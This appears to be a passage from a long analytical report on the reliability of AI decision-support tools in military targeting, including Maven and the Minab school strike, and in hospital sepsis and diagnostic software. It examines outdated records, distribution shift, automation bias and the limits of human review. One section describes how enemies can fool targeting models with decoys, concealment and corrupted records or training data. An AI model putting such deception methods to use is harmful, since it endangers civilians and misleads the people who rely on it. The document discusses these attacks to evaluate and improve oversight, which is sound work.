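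A general from outside Central Command submitted the inquiry's findings in April, but the command held on to them. Cohen reports that by early July nobody had asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the detailed review of imagery and other intelligence that almost always follows a notable strike. One of Cohen's sources thought the review and the inquiry could have run at the same time. A US official replied that the inquiry was meant to replace the review, and that the delay reflected failures going back years. President Trump said in July that he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

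According to Crust News, Bloomberg reported in October that the inquiry had been nearly finished for months and that it blamed flawed intelligence, old imagery and overreliance on AI. Defense Secretary Hegseth's advisers reportedly wanted to hold it until after the elections of 3 November. The inquiry's findings had apparently still not appeared two weeks after the vote, when Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) examined the "available evidence" on the strike's legality in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*. By comparison, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and give details after a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

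### How a correct reading spreads a wrong record

Software can process a record correctly and still recommend an attack on a school if the record is out of date. If a school is still listed as a naval facility, a system told to look for naval facilities should select it. The system then adds coordinates, a rank and a suitable weapon. All of these may be accurate, and together they make an old judgement look like a new finding, even though the coordinates don't show how the building is now used.

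The number of such errors grows with the age of the records and the length of the list. Suppose that 1% of listed buildings change from military to civilian use each year. After ten years the share of wrong records is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096

If 1% of building records went out of date each year, a list of 100 buildings with ten-year-old records would contain about ten mistakes, and a list of 1,000 would contain about 96. The 1% is invented, and nobody has published the real rate. Faster software doesn't lower the proportion of mistakes, but it lets a staff produce the longer list sooner.

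Bloomberg's sources said that Maven cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. Much of that work was probably clerical, but a planner who spends an hour with a file has more chance to notice the date on a photograph than one who sees the result as a line in a ranked list.

Armies made such mistakes long before they had AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA used outdated maps and misidentified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The strike killed three people. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, the agency's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was "spread thin". The New York Times, which recalls the case, reported a similar account of the Minab strike, and investigators did not yet know who had failed to check the data.

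Patients' records go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a doctor notes "possible penicillin allergy" because a child developed a rash during an infection. The next doctor copies the entry without "possible", and 20 years later the hospital's prescribing software still warns against penicillin. The software reads the record correctly, but the patient gets a second-choice antibiotic because of an allergy she may never have had. Copying is routine. *Characterizing the Source of Text in Electronic Health Record Progress Notes* (Wang, Khanna and Najafi, 2017) traced the text of 23,630 hospital notes and found that in a typical note clinicians had typed only 18% by hand and copied 46% from elsewhere. The rest was imported automatically. The study did not measure how much of the copied text was wrong.

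Patients often find the errors themselves. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care Notes* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) reports survey answers from 22,889 American patients who had read at least one of their doctors' notes in the past year. About 21% reported a mistake, and 42% of those considered it serious. The most serious mistakes often concerned diagnoses, medical history, or medications and allergies. Only about a fifth of the people invited took part, and the researchers did not check whether the reported mistakes were real, so the true error rate could be higher or lower.

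The woman with the supposed penicillin allergy can tell her doctor that she took the drug last year without trouble, and the doctor can test her before changing the record. An unconscious patient cannot do this, and some hospitals are slow to make corrections. The teachers in Minab could not correct the entry because they did not know about it and had nobody to write to, though they ran the school in plain view, with a website and a painted playground.

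### What Central Command changed

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises a September Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has also added more publicly available information on civilian activity and tightened the procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before a strike.

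The automated checks could well catch another error like the one at Minab. Some targeting experts had told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare the target list with public services such as Google Maps and send any conflict to a person. In this case, the school's website and the images would have conflicted with the list. However, no error rates for the new checks are public. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. The models have probably improved since then, but those figures are for recognising objects, and the new checks have to determine how a building is used.

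The databases already marked the information on Iranian targets as too old to use, but commanders went ahead anyway. They could bypass a new alert in the next war too. The stricter refresh procedures come closer to addressing the cause, particularly if they prevent anyone from approving a target until a named analyst has checked a recent image. It is not publicly known whether the procedures are that strict or whether a commander in a hurry can waive them.

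These checks also need people to carry them out. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a moribund career field and said he could barely find recruits for it in 2017. If the software flags several hundred doubtful buildings in the week before a war, somebody still has to examine each one.

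The gap in which the 2019 note was lost remains at least partly open. Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases by itself, for good reason: software that could rewrite target records might also spread its own mistakes through them. But if Maven now flags a playground on an old naval base, the entry stays wrong for every other system and planner that uses it until a person changes it.

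## When conditions change or an enemy deceives

A model can go out of date. Engineers train it on one set of examples, test it on similar ones and publish the score. If the hospital then admits different kinds of patients, or the army moves from desert to snow, the software runs as before, but the score may no longer reflect how well it performs. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build or test a system and the data it receives in use.

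The earlier examples of positive predictive value (PPV) varied only the base rate, but distribution shift can also change sensitivity and specificity. A detector trained to find tanks in the desert may rely partly on the contrast between dark metal and pale sand, and testing it on more desert images would not reveal that reliance.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs start to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software more than half of American hospitals used, released a model that updates each patient's sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outsiders had tested it properly.

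Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), using data from 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

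The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18%. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It correctly flagged the other 843, so only 12% of its alerts were correct (its PPV), and staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors had often already spotted the illness. Only 183 of the correct alerts were for patients who had not received antibiotics in time, the group an alarm could have helped most.

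Distribution shift does not explain all of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset from the moment a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model built this way can score well by detecting signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis. The Michigan team left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients.

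The variation in the sepsis score's accuracy between hospitals is better evidence that it did not generalize. External tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026).

Performance can also decline over time at a single hospital. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022) describes this decline in a different sepsis model, built on data from intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010. In a group of 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, 11 of them with sepsis, the model would miss one more case than its original results implied and raise seven more false alarms among the other 89.

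The pandemic brought a more sudden change. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020 because there were too many. COVID-19 can cause the same fever and fast breathing as sepsis, and the model's training data included no COVID-19 cases, so some of the extra alerts may have been false. But hospital patients that spring were probably also sicker than usual, so some may have been correct.

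The 2021 figures don't cover the second version of the model, which Epic released in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated that version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Each health system had first tuned the model on its own past patients. The new version did better than the old one in all four, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84, but its results still varied from one health system to another. The table shows the results for each health system at the alert threshold that catches 60% of its sepsis cases.

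| Health system | Threshold score | AUC | Visits with sepsis | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 4.1% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 6.4% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 0.90 | 3.5% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 1.8% | 20% |

At these thresholds, a patient with a score of 20 would set off an alert in Michigan but not in the other three systems. Michigan misses 40% of cases at its threshold of 14, and would have missed more if it had copied Emory's threshold of 37. MetroHealth has the best AUC, but its PPV is lower than Oregon's because sepsis is rarer among its patients.

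The model did worst at the two large referral centres, where the patients are more complicated and sepsis more often begins after admission. It is hard to predict which differences will matter. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025) reports that models built at academic hospitals worked at community hospitals, but not the other way round. The researchers' monitoring detected no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for heart damage, but it did detect one when another hospital changed the number of certain routine blood tests it ran.

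Even the improved model produces many false alarms. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that will begin within 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation* gives the new version an AUC of 0.86 when it counts each patient once, but 0.62 when it counts every score separately. The lower figure is closer to what nurses face, because they have to judge each score without knowing whether a higher one will follow. Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

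### Missiles from above and tanks in snow

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021), a Defense One article, reports an account of an experimental Air Force program by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official. The program first had to find a lone surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanting view. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said that with the new data the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its confidence in its answers was 90%.

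The 90% was the program's own estimate of its accuracy, not an earlier test result. A recognition model typically bases its confidence on how well an image fits the categories it has learned. If nothing fits, the nearest category may still get a high score. An officer therefore can't avoid the problem by accepting only high-confidence detections, because the confidence figure is reliable only in familiar conditions.

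Simpson did not say how many images were involved, so this is an anecdote about one prototype. Air Force Times still quoted it in 2026 and described the 25% as accuracy in real conditions, although the original article was about a test.

Most of the published figures for the Maven Smart System and the recognition models behind it come from journalists. The table draws on Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*; *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Katrina Manson's book; an interview with Manson in The Wire China; and York (2024), *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, which repeats figures from Bloomberg.

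| Conditions | Share correct | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| First combat trials, December 2017 | About 80% | Trajectory Magazine |
| Early use by special forces | Less than half | Kraus |
| The Philippines, after training on desert images | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, before retraining | 10% to 30% | The Wire China |
| Tanks, figures published by 2024 | About 60%, or 30% in snow | York |

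The figures can't be read as a trend, because nobody explains what counts as correct. The top two rows could both be true, even though they seem to contradict each other. A detector may label 80% of the vehicles in a video correctly and also draw so many boxes around rocks and shadows that most of its detections are wrong. In that case, 80% would be its sensitivity and "less than half" would be its PPV.

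York compares Maven's 60% with 84% for human analysts, but gives no figure for how analysts perform in snow. It is therefore unclear how much of Maven's drop to 30% came from unfamiliar images and how much from snow that would have hidden the tanks from people too. Manson told The Wire China that the project's staff struggled to measure accuracy, partly because they had no human baseline.

Retraining can restore some of the lost performance. At first, Maven's models in Ukraine could not recognise tanks with their turrets blown off, so they were useless for assessing damage. Manson recalls in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that the Americans collected new satellite images, including some of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had software companies retrain the models, sometimes overnight. The models' scores began to recover. According to Kraus, the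 XVIII Airborne Corps eventually passed as many as 267 possible targets to Ukraine in one day.

This took time and a long line of tanks in plain view. Armies don't always get such images before a war. The United States began collecting pictures of Chinese ships for this purpose in 2023, and its software has since recognised a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration. Manson adds that accuracy at sea is still not good enough, and that on a boat with one camera a drop of spray can interrupt the tracking. An army that relies on such models from the first hour of a war will be using them when they have been trained on the least data from that war.

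All these figures describe older models, and no newer official figure seems to be public. In Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), Cameron Stanley describes commanders who used to wait hours for satellite images and now get them within minutes, with the targets already marked. The article doesn't report how many of the marks are right.

### An opponent who chooses the conditions

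Snow in Ukraine can cause errors in targeting software by accident, but an enemy can look for the conditions that cause errors and create them deliberately. Decoys cause false alarms, and concealment causes missed detections. False information can also get into the records and training data on which later recommendations depend. Even an accurate image of a civilian building can mislead if fighters have moved in.

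Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, list misleading inputs and corrupted training data among the ways such systems could fail. They add that irregular tactics are by definition hard to anticipate in training data. CSET notes in its guidance for commanders that combat data are already scarce and that deception skews the data that exist.

Deception also undermines error estimates based on testing. If a detector makes no mistakes on 300 randomly chosen images, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that it is wrong on fewer than about 1% of images of that kind. That estimate applies to future images only if they come from the same mixture as the tested ones, and an enemy can change the mixture.

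Suppose a detector is right about 98% of launchers in ordinary conditions and 20% of launchers in some unusual condition. If s is the share of launchers in the unusual condition, then

accuracy = (1 − s) × 0.98 + s × 0.20

In a test where 5% of the launchers are in the unusual condition, the detector is 94% accurate. If the enemy puts half of its launchers in that condition, accuracy falls to 59%, or to 20% if it does so with all of them. The detector hasn't changed, and the 94% was correct for the launchers tested. If the test had left out the unusual condition, the results would not have shown how far accuracy could fall.

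Deception also tends to cause many errors at once. A decoy that fools one copy of the software will probably fool every copy until someone notices, and an officer who checks the same image may be fooled as well. The enemy can see which decoys drew fire, but the attacker may record a destroyed decoy as a destroyed launcher, so the software's official accuracy could rise while the deception is working.

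Deception can endanger civilians who had no part in it. On an ICRC blog, Viveros Álvarez, a member of a United Nations advisory body on AI, warns that if fighters unlawfully use one ambulance or school bus, a system might start treating all such vehicles as legitimate targets. If one ambulance in 500 carried fighters, a rule that flags every ambulance would be wrong about the other 499. Viveros Álvarez also fears inputs designed to make software classify civilian infrastructure as military, which would lead the software's users to attack people they did not want to harm.

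These warnings are based on experiments and hypothetical cases. None of the three publications reports how often enemies have fooled a targeting system in war. Deception also has limits, because decoys cost money, hidden launchers are harder to use, and large airbases are hard to disguise. Past accuracy is probably a better guide for targets like airbases than for a few trucks that can look like any others.

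### Distorted records and people who are fooled

In medicine, too, some people have reasons to shape the data. American hospitals bill by diagnosis, and federal agencies judge them by their sepsis rates, so the code on a patient's file affects the hospital's income and reputation. Singh's complaint about the Epic model was that departments and hospitals bill differently; he did not accuse anyone of cheating. A model that learns from these codes will partly learn billing habits. Patients also sometimes mislead their doctors, for instance about how much they drink.

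But a hospital that picks a profitable code distorts the data without meaning to make the software miss sepsis. Researchers can correct for the distortion by going back to laboratory results and treatment records, much as the Michigan team did when it used a stricter definition. An army can't check the enemy's files this way, and if it corrects for one deception, the enemy can try another.

Human analysts are not a reliable benchmark either. Kraus writes that during one early raid, Maven's software detected a person hiding in the bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. In 2021, the US mistakenly killed ten civilians in Kabul in a strike that did not involve Maven. A member of the project's team later made the untestable claim that the ten would have lived if the military had applied AI to its drone feeds sooner.

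People and software often fail in different conditions, which is an argument for using both. An analyst may overlook a figure in the bushes but recognise a tank without its turret. If an enemy that usually hides its launchers left six in an open field, an analyst might also wonder why, whereas a detector trained only to label objects would report them as launchers.

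## Whether the human check catches the machine's mistakes

When people worry about faulty software, hospitals and armed forces both respond that a person makes the decision. That person is a safeguard only if they are more likely to disagree with the software when it is wrong than when it is right.

Automation bias can lead to errors of commission and errors of omission. An error of commission is acting on a wrong recommendation, as when a radiologist calls a healthy woman back because the software marked a harmless patch. An error of omission is failing to act because the software gave no alert, as when a radiologist passes over a visible tumour that the software did not mark. Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, rejecting correct advice.

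A little algebra shows how these faults combine. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones that the reviewer catches, and r the share of right ones that the reviewer rejects. The share of wrong decisions after the review is

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × r

Suppose the software is wrong 10% of the time, and the reviewer catches 60% of its errors but also rejects 5% of its good advice. The missed errors make 4% of all decisions wrong and the mistaken rejections another 4.5%. The total is 8.5%, hardly better than the 10% without a reviewer. On a target list, though, the 4% are wrong targets that someone may attack, while the 4.5% are military targets that the reviewer rejected. The reviewer can therefore prevent more than half of the wrongful attacks even though overall accuracy barely improves.

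### Patriot and Vincennes

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery received no signal identifying the jet as friendly and had no data link to neighbouring units, and its crew had about a minute to decide. A British board of inquiry noted that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. In early April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

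These were errors of commission, but telling the crews to be more sceptical might not have helped much. They would have needed other evidence about the aircraft, and the crew that fired on the Tornado had almost none.

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* gives this as an example of the harm algorithm aversion can do. In its account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgement. The US Navy's investigation found that Aegis had recorded the aircraft climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending. The case is not a pure example of algorithm aversion, since the crew may have misread or overlooked the data because they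 expected an attack, without ever deciding to distrust the machine.

Telling crews to trust their systems less (the lesson from the Patriot cases alone) or more (the lesson from the Vincennes alone) would not help them distinguish a right reading from a wrong one.

### The West Point experiment

*What is Human in Judgment?*, by Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin, presents what they call the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 the researchers surveyed 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public who had taken the same test in 2022. The public group came from a larger survey in nine countries and included only people aged 25 or younger who had attended university.

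Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten aircraft, five easier and five harder, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. They answered, received advice, and could then change their answers.

The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and the advice was either right or wrong, which made eight conditions. In a ninth, participants received no advice and could not revise their answer.

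The main results cover the easier rounds with AI advice, because in the harder rounds one of the three features was not visible in the picture, so nobody could fully check the answer.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Counted as rejecting right advice, share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
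| Followed wrong advice, share of trials with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9% and the 8.3% describe the same behaviour with different denominators. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials, or 3.9%. But the advice was right in about half of the 516 trials, so this mistake was possible in only about 258. Dividing 20 by 258 gives about 8%. The regression includes only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice score, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. It gives 8.3% for the cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%). A commander needs these higher figures because they measure how often people switch to a wrong answer when the AI's advice is wrong.

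The 44% and 45% for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. Dividing them by only the trials with correct advice would mean that both groups rejected good advice about nine times in ten, which is implausible. The reason is probably how the researchers counted. They defined following advice as switching to it, and judging by the number of trials, they seem to have included those in which the first answer already matched the advice. A cadet who answered correctly, received advice that agreed with him and kept his answer would then count as averse to algorithms.

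A rough correction, which assumes that first answers were as accurate as in practice, suggests that cadets rejected correct advice in about half of the cases where it contradicted them, and the public in about four-fifths. The cadets might therefore also have done better than the public on aversion, although the published comparison shows no difference. The correction is rough because practice had no time limit. The advice was also right only about half the time, so ignoring it was not unreasonable.

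Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as well tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The label had almost no effect on the public. Kahn and her colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It shows that cadets pay attention to claims about testing, but in the experiment the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right. In the field, such a label helps only if the tests resemble the conditions of use.

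The evidence that the cadets showed less automation bias than the public sample is reasonably solid, but the reason is less clear. The cadets were American and mostly male, while the public sample was international and mostly female. The surveys were also three years apart, and chatbots became popular in between. Kahn and her colleagues suspect that West Point's training explains the difference, but they did not test this, and in their regression, knowledge and experience of AI did not predict automation bias.

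The cadets were also not yet officers. They volunteered for a 12-minute survey for a few bonus points, and no lives depended on their answers. Finally, the design could not measure errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. These errors matter more now that the Maven Smart System can flag inconsistencies in a target's record, because an officer who gets no flag may assume that the building has passed a check.

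### Doctors with wrong advice

Some experiments on doctors have found much higher rates of automation bias. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, described by Sánchez, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting mammogram findings. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

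| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists judged fewer than half of the cases correctly when the suggestion was wrong. Sánchez warns against applying these figures to clinics, because the product was fictitious and its suggestions were wrong unusually often. However, rarer errors might be harder to catch. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?*, reports that people make significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies.

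Better software can still be safer overall when its users catch a smaller share of its errors. If a system is wrong in 10% of cases and its users catch 60% of the errors, 4% of cases go wrong. If an improved version is wrong in 2% of cases and users catch only 10% of the errors, 1.8% go wrong. But the human check now corrects only 0.2% of cases, down from 6%.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured automation bias and algorithm aversion separately. They looked only at cases in which accepting or rejecting the advice could change the outcome, which avoided the counting problem in the West Point study. They gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an answer from a language model (software that generates text) with its cited sources, and could revise their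 own answer.

The physicians' accuracy rose overall, but they rejected good advice at about the same rate as they accepted bad advice. They kept a wrong answer in 61 of the 171 cases (36%) where the model was right, and gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases (35%) where the model was wrong.

Physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they judged that at least one cited source supported the model's wrong answer, and in 2 of 25 when they judged that none did. The study did not assign convincing sources at random, so the cases that had them may have been harder. Still, a source that looks relevant can make a wrong answer more persuasive, and several intelligence reports attached to a target file could have the same effect on a hurried officer.

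Doctors can still be misled by AI errors when they have some training in AI and can choose whether to use it. In the randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult ChatGPT if they wanted to, and about 70% did. One group could see error-free advice, and the other could see advice with serious errors that the researchers had inserted. According to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, the group with the errors scored significantly lower for diagnostic reasoning. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether bad advice is worse than none. A simulation with 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, did include a baseline, and accuracy fell significantly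 below it when the AI advice was wrong.

A trial with pathologists, who examine tissue under a microscope, had a much better result. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and that a pathologist harmfully adopted its error in only 12 of them. Total harm would have been small anyway because the AI rarely erred, but 10% is also a low rate of following bad advice.

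One likely reason is that pathologists can check the AI's prediction against the tissue in front of them. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to check. Officers may therefore defer more on targets such as command posts, which they usually cannot confirm from an image.

Explanations from the software do not reliably help people catch its mistakes. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and pictures meant to explain the advice did not remove the effect.

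### Skill that fades

A reviewer who has relied on software for months may also become worse at the job. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and software can mark suspicious growths on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced such software at the end of 2021 but still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared the examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

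Before, the 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4%. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The study was observational, however, and something else may have changed over the winter. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill learned over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software's marks, a habit they could presumably unlearn faster than they could regain a lost skill.

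Either explanation would be a problem for a human check. For example, the planners who match weapons to targets gained their experience by doing work that software now takes over. An army could measure the effect by regularly having analysts prepare some targets without software and comparing their error rates over the years.

### The Washington hearing and the case for training

Witnesses at a hearing on military AI warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held the hearing on 16 September 2026. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie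 Endowment, a university ethics centre and the Institute for Innovative Governance.

In June, Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) had similarly warned that the protection of civilians could decline gradually as states accept less human judgement and treat a system's probabilities as legal assessments. This could happen without any single officer making an obvious mistake.

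A common reply to such warnings is that training can teach people to match their trust in a system to its accuracy. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration that asks states to reduce automation bias by training the people who use military AI. Kahn and her colleagues conclude from the cadets' results that, with training and practice, people can use such systems safely and effectively.

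The evidence that training helps is mixed. The cadets did better than the public, but the physicians in the ChatGPT trial had taken a 20-hour course and still did worse with flawed advice. Training also cannot make up for bad procedures. Kahn and her colleagues acknowledge that even an unbiased operator can make bad decisions if an army's procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

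### Time, information, authority and feedback

If N nominations arrive in a day and each needs k checks of t minutes, the checks take N × k × t / 60 hours. The table assumes that reviewers work ten hours a day. Its top row uses 100 nominations, the daily output in the title of The Conversation's *Israel's AI can produce 100 bombing targets a day in Gaza*. The other rows use the average number of targets per day in the 2026 air campaign against Iran, about 340, and the rough total for the campaign's first day.

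| Nominations per day | Minutes for each with ten reviewers | Reviewers needed for two half-hour checks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 10 |
| 340 | 18 | 34 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 100 |

The figures for Iran count targets attacked, and staff had prepared many of those before the war. Nominations also outnumber attacks if reviewers reject any. If they reject half, they have to check 200 nominations to approve 100, twice as many as if they rejected none. When a commander demands a fixed number of approved targets per day, the easiest way for reviewers to meet it is to reject fewer. Viveros Álvarez argues that mass production of targets can reduce the human role to pressing a button, and one Israeli officer reportedly spent 20 seconds on each Lavender target, which is close to that.

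More time helps only if the reviewer has something to check against, since a check that relies on the software's own data tends to repeat its mistakes. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of one way to give reviewers more information. All 72 physicians, who were trained in AI, could consult ChatGPT's advice on six cases, and the advice on three contained serious errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests, and a score and traffic-light rating for the advice in each case. Three other language models supplied the ratings.

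The physicians with these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial cannot separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. Different language models may also make the same mistakes, so a green light is weaker evidence than a laboratory result. But the warnings were cheap, and they directed doctors' attention to particular cases rather than requiring more care with every case.

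On 17 July 2026, Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act in the US Congress. The bill would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a second, non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) adds that for five years, the second source could not be one that AI alone had generated, and that the Pentagon would have to identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and stopping the use of force.

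The rule on sources would be an improvement, but a non-AI source may not be independent of the data the AI used. People compiled the database behind the Minab strike, so an officer who checked Maven's recommendation against it would have used a non-AI source and found that the two agreed. The rule would have helped only if it required evidence from outside that database, such as a recent image of the playground.

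According to Small Wars Journal, control over such weapons cannot depend only on "who clicks last". The last person to click also needs the authority to refuse. A radiologist can dismiss a mark without anyone's permission, and if the mark was a false alarm, the programme loses nothing. An officer who delays approving a target may have to justify the delay to a commander who wants more targets. When commanders bypass warnings about old intelligence, as they reportedly did before the Minab strike, a well-calibrated analyst can be right about a building without changing the decision. An army could protect reviewers by letting any of them stop a planned strike on a fixed site until someone has resolved the doubt, and by recording the name of anyone who overrules them.

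Reviewers also need feedback to learn when to trust a system, and targeting staff seldom get feedback as clear as a biopsy result. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop* points out that targeting staff see the effects of an attack through the same data systems that informed the decision. If those systems record a strike on the wrong building as a success, the officer who approved it has more reason to trust the next recommendation.

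Armies could give reviewers faster feedback by planting errors. Airports insert pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of harmless bags to see whether screeners notice. A targeting staff could similarly mix false nominations, such as a clinic labelled as a depot, with the real ones, as long as a separate team withdrew any approved fakes before they reached a pilot. If reviewers approved 20 of 50 planted errors, the army would know that its check catches about 60% of errors like those. It would also have to track how many good nominations the reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 50.

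## Language models as advisers to doctors and commanders

Most of the systems described so far are classifiers, which sort cases and produce a mark, a label or a score. A language model, which is trained on huge amounts of text to generate more of it, can do more. It can summarise a patient's whole file or a stack of intelligence reports, rank the possible explanations and write an argument for one of them. The user can then ask it questions.

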